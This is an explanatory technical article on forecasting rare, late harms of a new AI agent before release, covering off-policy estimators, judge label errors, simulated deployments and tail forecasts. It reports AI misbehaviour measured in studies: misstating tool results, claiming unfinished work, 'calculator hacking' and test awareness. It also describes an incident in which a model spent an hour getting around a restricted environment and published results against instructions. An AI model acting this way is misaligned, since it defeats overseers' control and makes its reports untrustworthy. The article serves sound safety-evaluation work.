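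In the example, Ψ is 1.36 for complete logs and 1.82 for logs cut at 20 steps. Both values are low because Ψ depends mainly on pairs that the new model visits often. The stage-three shortcut contributes only 0.02 of the 1.36. If the logs contained a tenth as many of these shortcuts, Ψ would rise to 1.55, but the relative standard error with exact occupancy ratios would rise from 11.4% to 36%. A developer should therefore check each term for the pairs that lead to the harm, as well as the total.

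### Weak overlap and capped weights

Many error guarantees assume that the occupancy ratio has a fixed upper limit. A small table has one whenever coverage holds, but a process with unlimited states may not. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, only require large ratios to become rare quickly enough. For some positive δ and constant C,

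chance that a logged state's ratio is at least y ≤ C / y^(1+δ).

They study a single record of T steps, which a developer could form by joining finished episodes end to end. If δ is above 1, the average squared ratio is finite and the mean squared error can shrink as 1/T. If δ is below 1, the error shrinks more slowly, as T^(−2δ/(1+δ)). Halving the typical error takes four times as much data if δ is above 1, and eight times as much if δ is 0.5.

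If the task in the example had infinitely many stages instead of three, each further stage would multiply the ratio by 2.57 and the old model's chance of reaching that stage by 0.092. The ratio would have no upper limit, but δ would be about 1.5, so the usual rate would apply. If the new model took shortcuts on 5% of its steps instead of 3%, δ would fall to 0.8.

Mehrabi and Wager also derive δ from how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. The usual rate is guaranteed if each step shrinks that influence by a larger factor than the largest action ratio. If the largest ratio is 3, the influence must fall by more than two thirds per step, which is unrealistic for an agent that works on one task for dozens of steps. If the influence took ten steps to fall to a third, halving the typical error could require about 2,000 times as much data, and no estimator can do better on the hardest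 problems of this kind.

The usual remedy is to cap the weights, replacing every weight above a limit τ with τ. Statisticians call this truncating the weights, but unlike truncation of the logs, it removes no steps from the record. A lower cap reduces variance and increases bias. For δ below 1, the variance is proportional to τ^(1−δ)/T and the squared bias is proportional to τ^(−2δ). The two balance when τ = T^(1/(1+δ)), so the cap should rise as data accumulate.

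In one simulation of a process with 20 states, Mehrabi and Wager gave the true ratios to a capped and an uncapped estimator. The largest ratio was about 2 × 10¹³, and the capped estimator had a much smaller error. However, average rewards ranged only from 5 to 8.9 across the states, so reducing the weight of rarely visited states added little error.

Capping the weights can strongly bias the estimate of a rare harm because the step that leads to the harm has the largest weight. With complete logs and exact ratios, a cap of 10 would lower the average estimate from 1.318% to 0.772%, which is 41% too low. The standard error would fall only from 11.4% to 6.7% of the true value. Mehrabi and Wager's estimator can avoid much of this bias because, like the doubly robust estimator, it applies the weights only to the prediction errors of a fitted Q. If Q is exact, capping adds no bias. A developer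 can also repeat the estimate with several caps. If the estimate keeps rising with the cap, it depends on the large weights that the cap reduces.

### Worst-case limits for unfinished episodes

The flow-equation estimate from 20-step logs depends on the Markov property and on stable dynamics. To check how much it depends on them, the developer can drop both assumptions and apply product importance sampling to the first 20 steps. By this estimate, the new model causes harm within those steps in 0.63% of episodes, and 12.6% of episodes are still running at the end of them. The overall harm rate is then 0.63% if every unfinished episode is counted as harmless and 13.3% if every one is counted as harmful.

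The true outcome probability lies between these limits whatever happens after step 20, as long as the logs have coverage within the first 20 steps, the action probabilities are known and the labels are correct. With 100,000 logs, allowing for random error widens the range only slightly, to about 0.4%–13.6%.

The distance between the limits equals the share of unfinished episodes, so more logs of the same length cannot reduce it. Longer logs can.

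| Truncation level H | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63% | 13.3% |
| 30 | 0.99% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 1.27% | 1.74% |
| 100 | 1.318% | 1.319% |

The range narrows quickly here because episodes last only about ten steps on average. In long agent runs, the product weights may become too variable before enough episodes have finished. The developer can then calculate the limits for the old model alone, which needs no weights. At 20 steps, those limits are 0.03% and 12.4%.

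The new model's risk would be 13.3%, the upper end of the range, only if every unfinished episode ended in harm, and a wide range does not make that likely. But the width does show that the flow equation's relative standard error of 4.4% covers only random error. If tasks became harder to finish after step 20, as in the earlier variation with a true value of 2.2%, the logs and the standard error would be the same.

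A weaker assumption can narrow the range without reducing it to a single value. Suppose the developer assumes that no group of unfinished episodes goes on to cause harm at a higher rate than the 23.6% the model estimates for stage three. The upper limit then falls to 0.63% + 12.6% × 0.236, or 3.6%.

### Errors in the outcome labels

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows which logs contain the harm. In practice, a language model judge often labels them. Suppose the harm occurs in one episode in 10,000, and the judge detects 90% of harmful episodes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a million episodes, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, and the share of episodes it flags is about 11 times the true rate of harm.

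*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, shows that when an outcome has a 1% base rate, at least half of a tool's flags can be right only if the tool is at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the required ratio is 9,999, while the judge in the example has a ratio of 900.

If the two error rates are known, a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the flagged share is the sum of detected harms and false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

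true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here the flagged share is 0.10899%, so the corrected rate is 0.00899% / 0.899, or 0.01%, as it should be. But the result depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the developer took the false-positive rate to be 0.09%, the estimate would double, and at 0.11% it would be negative.

Developers usually estimate the error rates from episodes that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates in its confidence intervals. So does *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, which resamples the human labels along with the model outputs. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction's variance grows as 1/J², where J is the sensitivity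 minus the false-positive rate. J is 0.899 here, close to its maximum of 1. A judge with such a high J can still be inadequate for a rare outcome, because estimating its false-positive rate to within a tenth of the harm's true rate would take about 10 million labelled harmless episodes.

Having experts review every flagged log takes much less work. Among 100,000 logs, the judge would flag about 109, of which 9 would be actual harms. The review removes the false alarms without an estimate of their rate, so the only remaining errors are the harms that the judge missed.

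Label errors also distort comparisons between models. In the three-stage example, with complete episodes, the same judge would flag 0.169% of the old model's episodes and 1.285% of the new model's. The new model would appear 7.6 times as dangerous as the old one, when it is actually 17.1 times as dangerous. A judge that checks every step, with a 0.1% false-positive rate per step, would distort the comparison more, because it would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless ten-step episodes.

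Landesberg and Narayan use the judge's numerical score instead of a yes-or-no flag. A more reliable but expensive source, such as a human expert, labels a small sample of responses. From that sample, they fit a function f that converts the judge's score S into an expected label Y. The estimate for a new model is

average of f(S) over all its responses + average of Y − f(S) over the labelled sample.

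The second term corrects any remaining average error. In the main test, the expensive source was GPT-5 rather than human experts, and the judge was a model about 16 times cheaper. In 50 repetitions, ordinary 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true average. About 95% of intervals contained it when the correction was applied and f was refitted on each resampled data set.

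Because f may not be accurate for a new model, Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 labels for each model and testing whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero. A deliberately unhelpful model failed this test, with converted scores that overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, if a harm occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing none, so the test would almost never detect a judge that missed every harm.

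Oversampling suspicious episodes for labelling would help, but it changes the share of harmful cases in the sample. In a separate experiment on pairs of responses, the score-based method had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. When the labelled sample had 30% or 70% positive cases instead of about 51%, the score-based estimates were off by about 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed nearly unbiased. A developer who oversamples suspicious episodes therefore needs to record each episode's chance of selection and weight the labels to correct for it.

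### Targeted trials that fill the gaps

If the logs fail these checks, the developer can collect a few more episodes where the evidence is thinnest. Li, Bi and Ding call these extra trials probes. Their method, CAD, chooses a probe policy that makes the combined data resemble the new model's occupancy as closely as possible. If x is the occupancy of the probe policy and α is the probes' share of all trajectories, the method chooses x to minimise Ψ with

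q(s, a) = (1 − α) × d_b(s, a) + α × x(s, a).

An extra visit to a pair lowers Ψ in proportion to the square of its occupancy ratio, so a small budget goes mostly to the pairs with the largest ratios. But the method can only choose visits that some policy could produce. For every state s, x must satisfy a discounted flow equation:

sum over a of x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × μ(s) + γ × sum over (s′, a′) of P(s|s′, a′) × x(s′, a′).

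In the three-stage example, a probe would have to pass through stages one and two to reach stage three. Once the method has found x, the probe policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

The developer does not know P or the new model's occupancies in advance, so CAD works in rounds:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all the data so far. An action with no data gets an equal chance of leading to each state.
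2. Use these probabilities to calculate the new model's occupancies over H steps.
3. Find the best x and convert it into a probe policy.
4. Run this round's probes and add them to the data.
5. After the last round, recalculate the occupancies and weight each reward by d_π / (q + λ), where λ is a very small constant that prevents division by zero.

Li, Bi and Ding use three rounds. When the state is continuous, they group its values into cells and simulate the new policy in fitted models of the environment.

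They tested CAD on three tasks. In Gridworld, an agent must walk around a wall to a goal, but the old policy rarely gets past the wall. In LunarLander, the new policy lands a spacecraft as the old policy does, but sometimes fires a side engine near the ground. The third task uses road scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a driving simulator. Its old policy is recorded human driving, and its new one is a trained driving policy. The table gives root mean squared errors, in each task's own units, for logs alone and for three kinds of probe.

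| Task | Logs alone | Random probes | Running the new policy | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 100 logs and 5 probes | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 logs and 50 probes | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Waymo, 1,000 logs and 50 probes | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

The true value in Gridworld was 3.02, so the estimate from logs alone was hardly better than always estimating zero. Five CAD probes reduced the error to about 10% of the true value. In LunarLander, an error of 5.3 is still large because the true value was about 14.

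CAD's advantage over running the new policy shrinks as the number of probes grows. With 200 probes in Gridworld, both methods had errors below 0.1. On the Waymo task with 500 logs and 100 probes, running the new policy did slightly better, with an error of 0.016 against CAD's 0.017, although the difference was within random error.

None of these tests targeted a rare, late outcome. Li, Bi and Ding estimate a discounted value, and with the Waymo task's discount factor of 0.9, a collision after 50 steps counts only about 0.5% as much as one at the start. They leave probes for unusually bad outcomes to future work. Their error bound is also too loose to help, since one of its terms alone exceeds 10⁸ with the λ of 10⁻⁶ used in Gridworld.

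The three-stage example suggests how much targeted trials could improve the estimate for a rare harm. Suppose the developer has 100,000 old-model logs cut at 20 steps and also runs 1,000 targeted trials to their true end. Each trial takes a shortcut in stages one and two, then only normal steps. The trials add about 10,000 normal steps in stage three to the 2,860 already in the logs, and the relative standard error of the flow-equation estimate falls from 4.4% to 2.3%. The same improvement would otherwise take about 280,000 more old-model logs. Because the trials steer the agent towards the harm, they belong in a test environment, and their results carry over to deployment only if the real environment responds the same way.

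## What can the estimate say about the risk of deploying a new model?

The outcome probability is for a single episode, but a release involves thousands or millions of episodes, and the developer wants to know how many harms to expect among them.

### From one episode to a whole deployment

For N independent episodes, each with outcome probability v,

expected number of harmful episodes = N × v

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − v)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Nv) when v is small.

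In 1,000 episodes of the three-stage example, the old model would cause 0.8 harms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 54%. The new model would cause about 13 on average, and at least one would be almost certain. In 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one harm would be above 99.9% for both models, although the expected numbers are 8 and 132. The expected number is therefore usually more informative for comparing models. The chance of at least one harm is most useful for outcomes so severe that a single one is unacceptable.

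The chance of at least one harmful output is close to the expected number, N × v, only when N × v is far below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. A footnote equates the chance of at least one harmful output with the expected number, which is 1, but the chance is about 63%.

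The formulas also assume that v is known. Suppose the developer thinks that v is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is one in a million, so the developer should expect ten harms in ten million episodes. But the chance of at least one harm is only about 50%, while the formula gives 99.995% if v is set to its average. The expected number of harms depends only on the average of v, but the chance of at least one also depends on how uncertain the developer is about v.

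An error in the estimated probability of harm causes a proportional error in the expected number of harms. For 100,000 episodes of the new model, the true expected number is 1,318. A developer who treated every log cut off at 20 steps as harmless would expect 627.

### When tests show no harm

Suppose the developer runs the new model n times and sees no harm. If the outcome probability were v, the chance of seeing no harm would be (1 − v)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the outcome probability is below 3/n if the runs are complete, independent and typical of deployment, and the judge recognises every harm.

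This limit is weak when the deployment is much larger than the test. After 100,000 test runs without a harm, the limit is 0.003%, which still allows 300 harms in ten million episodes. To show that fewer than one harm is expected, the test would need three times as many runs as the deployment has episodes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development can become prominent in deployment.

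If none of the old model's logs contain harm, the developer multiplies this limit by the largest possible product weight to get the new model's limit. With 1,000 complete logs, that is 27 × 0.3%, or 8.1%.

### Upper limits and release thresholds

Suppose the developer will release the new model only if its outcome probability is below 1.2%. The true value is 1.318%, so the model should not be released. With 100,000 complete old-model logs, product importance sampling has a standard error of 0.156 percentage points, and its estimate would be below 1.2% about 22% of the time.

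The developer can instead require the 95% upper confidence limit to be below the threshold. This limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and it exceeds the true value in about 95% of hypothetical data sets. Under this rule, the new model would pass only about 1% of the time.

A point estimate can make a model look safe when there is too little data to tell. If none of 1,000 logs contains the harm, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, so the model would pass even under the 1.645 rule. The limit of 8.1%, which does not use the calculated standard error, correctly blocks the release. The limit also falls as harmless logs accumulate, so the developer of a safer model has a reason to collect more data.

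Neither version of the limit covers bias. For logs cut at 20 steps, the worst-case range described earlier reaches 13.3%, far above the threshold.

### Simulating a deployment with old conversations

A developer can also place the new model in conversations that users had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach on OpenAI's GPT-5 series of ChatGPT models. It works as follows:

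1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model as a grader to measure how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

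The researchers measured 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content or support, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine covered misalignment and awareness of being tested. These nine included inventing facts, claiming to have finished work that the model had not done, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

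Real conversations also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to that for real conversations.

### How the forecasts compared with rates after release

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In the 13 cases where the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

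The sizes of the rates were harder to predict. The table shows six of the behaviours, as incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
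| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases and all 20 behaviours, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91. Part of this agreement comes from stable differences between behaviours. For example, inventing facts was far more common than extremism in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A stricter test compares the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's rates. On the main scoring rule, the simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. It was more useful where behaviour changed. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation's forecast was closer for 8 of them.

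The simulation also outperformed rate estimates from the difficult prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours. The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also revised the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

For calculator hacking, the forecast was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong. A confidence limit would not have revealed the problem. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5.2, it rested on three or four incidents, and the 95% upper limit would have been below 5 per 100,000, while the real rate was 35.2. Forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours, so a developer who compared them with a threshold would need a margin for this kind of error as well as for sampling error.

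After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. To get an upper limit, they assumed that the search finds every kind that occurs at least ten times and that at most ten new kinds exist. Under these assumptions, any new kind has a rate below 0.00286%, with 95% confidence. The 3/n rule would give 0.0004%, but it assumes that the search would detect even a single case. A behaviour with a rate just below 0.00286% would occur about 28,600 times in a billion responses.

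### What the simulation corrects

In off-policy terms, each conversation up to a user message is a state s, and the next response is an action a. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let T_b and T_π be the average numbers of responses per conversation with the old and new models. The simulation estimates

simulated rate = sum over s of [ d_b(s) / T_b ] × sum over a of π(a|s) × c(s, a),

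whereas the rate after release is

real rate = sum over s of [ d_π(s) / T_π ] × sum over a of π(a|s) × c(s, a).

Both formulas use the new model's responses, but the simulated rate uses the states that the old model reached. It therefore corrects for the new model's different actions at the last step, but not for how its earlier actions change which states it reaches. Generating the response directly avoids the variance of an action ratio, but the simulation leaves out the state ratio d_π(s) / d_b(s), which marginalized importance sampling would include.

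Applying the same procedure to single steps of the three-stage example gives the following results.

| Event | Simulated, per episode | True value, per episode | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in stage one | 0.275 | 0.236 | +17% |
| Shortcut in stage two | 0.0253 | 0.0558 | −55% |
| Shortcut in stage three (harm) | 0.00232 | 0.01318 | −82% |

The new model takes three times as many shortcuts in every state, so the simulated harm rate is three times the old model's rate. But the new model also visits stage three 5.7 times as often, and the simulation doesn't account for this increase. The error can be larger for later outcomes, because more of the new model's actions precede them.

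In ChatGPT conversations, the drift mattered much less. The researchers measured it by having GPT-5.4 respond to conversations that had started with GPT-5.2 and to others that had started with GPT-5.4. If drift had been the only source of error, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the 20 behaviours can each occur within a single response at any point in a conversation, which may explain why earlier turns mattered so little. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The researchers suspect the main cause was a separate system for generating responses, and have since fixed the problem.

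Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary tests, but it would help in the three-stage example. If the new model controlled the last ten steps before each possible harm instead of only the last one, the estimate would rise from 0.23% to 0.77%. With 20 steps it would be 1.14%, which is still 13% too low. The developer could instead multiply the simulated rate in stage three by the state ratio, which would give 1.318%, but this requires logs that cover stage three and a state that many conversations share.

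### Extending the simulation to agent runs

A single user message can start an agent run with hundreds of tool calls. If the simulation regenerates the whole run, it includes the new model's drift within that run, but it still doesn't correct for drift across earlier user messages.

The difficulty is simulating the tools. The unreleased model can't work on live systems because it might cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

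The paper tested realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asking which was real. When the simulation used all of these aids, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. Simulating GPT-5.4 in contexts from its own logs gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. For the newer GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts but no misbehaviour rates from after the model's release.

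The original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is also when correcting for drift matters most. A realistic-looking run can still misrepresent a rare outcome, for example if the simulated environment lacks a weakness that the real one has.

The estimate can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause misbehaviour and then correcting for the resulting bias.

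### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to show

Some methods use the risk of individual queries to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. This probability can be small but nonzero even if the query's first hundred responses are harmless.

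Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method converts each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assumes that, for the highest scores,

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b.

It fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score at that level,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

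In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a probability of at least about 1.7%.

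If a deployment draws one response to each of n queries, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

This replaces the single outcome probability v in the earlier formula with a separate value for each query. The chance can be high even if no individual query is likely to fail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on sets of up to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in the larger set were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. For the chance of at least one failure, forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

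These errors are large, but the method can warn of failures that do not occur during testing. A similar test on power-seeking and other misaligned choices varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) instead of the query. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but those tests used artificial multiple-choice questions.

The forecasts require deployment queries to resemble the test queries, and the experiments never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven language models they tested, the forecast of the highest probability was too low.

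The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The scores may not follow a straight line at the extreme, and the test set may lack a rare kind of high-risk query. For example, if one query in 10,000 has a 50% chance of causing harm and all others have none, a test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing every risky one. The estimate would then miss the risk, because the scores of the other queries contain no information about it.

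Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst risks become easier to forecast. In one of their experiments, the outcome depends on several steps an agent takes to cross a grid with rare traps. The agent's risk score for a layout is its expected regret, the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14.

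### Rare outcomes after many steps

For a long interaction, the natural equivalent of a query is the starting context, and the elicitation probability is the chance that an episode starting there ends in harm. The average of this probability over starting contexts is the outcome probability. Measuring the elicitation probability means running many complete episodes from each context. Jones and colleagues often avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability of one specific harmful text, but an agent can reach the same harm through many different sequences of actions. In the three-stage example, every episode starts in the same state, so there is only one elicitation probability and no tail to extrapolate.

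Angell and colleagues make repeated sampling more efficient for single responses. They change a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this altered model, and correct the estimate by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The altered model serves as the behaviour policy, but the evaluator designs it to produce the rare outcome. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

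They also found that rewording a request could change its risk by orders of magnitude. The open model Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request and 0.15% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A developer therefore needs many versions of each request. Forecasts for unseen requests worked well, but the test was easy because the researchers randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test set and the simulated deployment.

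Angell and colleagues propose, but do not test, an extension to conversations that multiplies the probability ratios over all turns and uses a simulated user to write the replies. Multiplying the ratios would make the variance grow, as it does in product importance sampling, unless the altered model stayed close to the original for most of the conversation.

Another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the three-stage example, these would be passing each of the three stages, each with a probability of 23.6%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this idea to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generate the prompts from an artificial distribution, so they caution against reading the probabilities as rates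 in deployment. To do something equivalent for agents, a developer would save runs that had reached stage two and restart the new model from there. This would require an environment that can be saved and restored.

### A failure after an hour of attempts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a late failure during internal testing. The company had told a model to share its results only on an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the task's instructions, which asked for a public submission. A restricted environment should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a way around the restriction and published the results.

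Earlier models usually stopped at such a barrier and returned to the user, so their logs would contain few or no examples of what happens after an hour of attempts. Because of this lack of coverage, no reweighting of those logs could have predicted the outcome. Regenerating the whole run with the new model might have predicted it, but only if the simulation had lasted long enough and reproduced the weakness in the environment.

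OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and concluded that evaluations should match the length of real runs. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. If that raises the chance of harm at later steps, the flow equation's estimate will be too low unless the state records how long the run has lasted or whether the model still follows its instructions.

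### Changes after release

An estimate reflects the users, tasks and safeguards that produced the logs. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, but even these can't show how people will use a capability that the old model lacked. Jones and colleagues add that malicious users may adapt their requests to the new model.

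Users may also give a more capable model longer tasks. Suppose a normal step in the three-stage example ended the task with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1. The new model's average episode would grow from 10.2 to 19.5 steps, and its outcome probability would rise from 1.318% to 5.6%. The risk would more than quadruple even though the average length would less than double, because the agent would have more time to pass every stage. A developer with a transition table can calculate such scenarios before release by changing the relevant entries, which isn't possible with an estimate from product weights.

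Safeguards change how episodes end. After the incident, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it, after which the user can let it continue. Suppose a similar monitor caught half of all shortcuts in the example. If every pause ended the episode, the new model's outcome probability would fall by a factor of eight, to 0.16%. If users approved half of the paused shortcuts, the probability would be 0.56%. Logs from before the monitor existed can't show how often users would approve.

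Removing a safeguard can increase the risk. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off agent runs at a critical decision and had 20 models choose the next action. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of cases that had been safe became unsafe. The models may not have behaved more recklessly, since the same action can be safe if a person must confirm it and unsafe if it runs immediately.

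A limited release can test the estimate under real conditions. If the outcome probability is 1.318%, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm in 226 completed episodes. The developer must wait for the episodes to finish, or the count will miss the late harms. For an outcome that occurs once in a million episodes, the same check would take about three million episodes.
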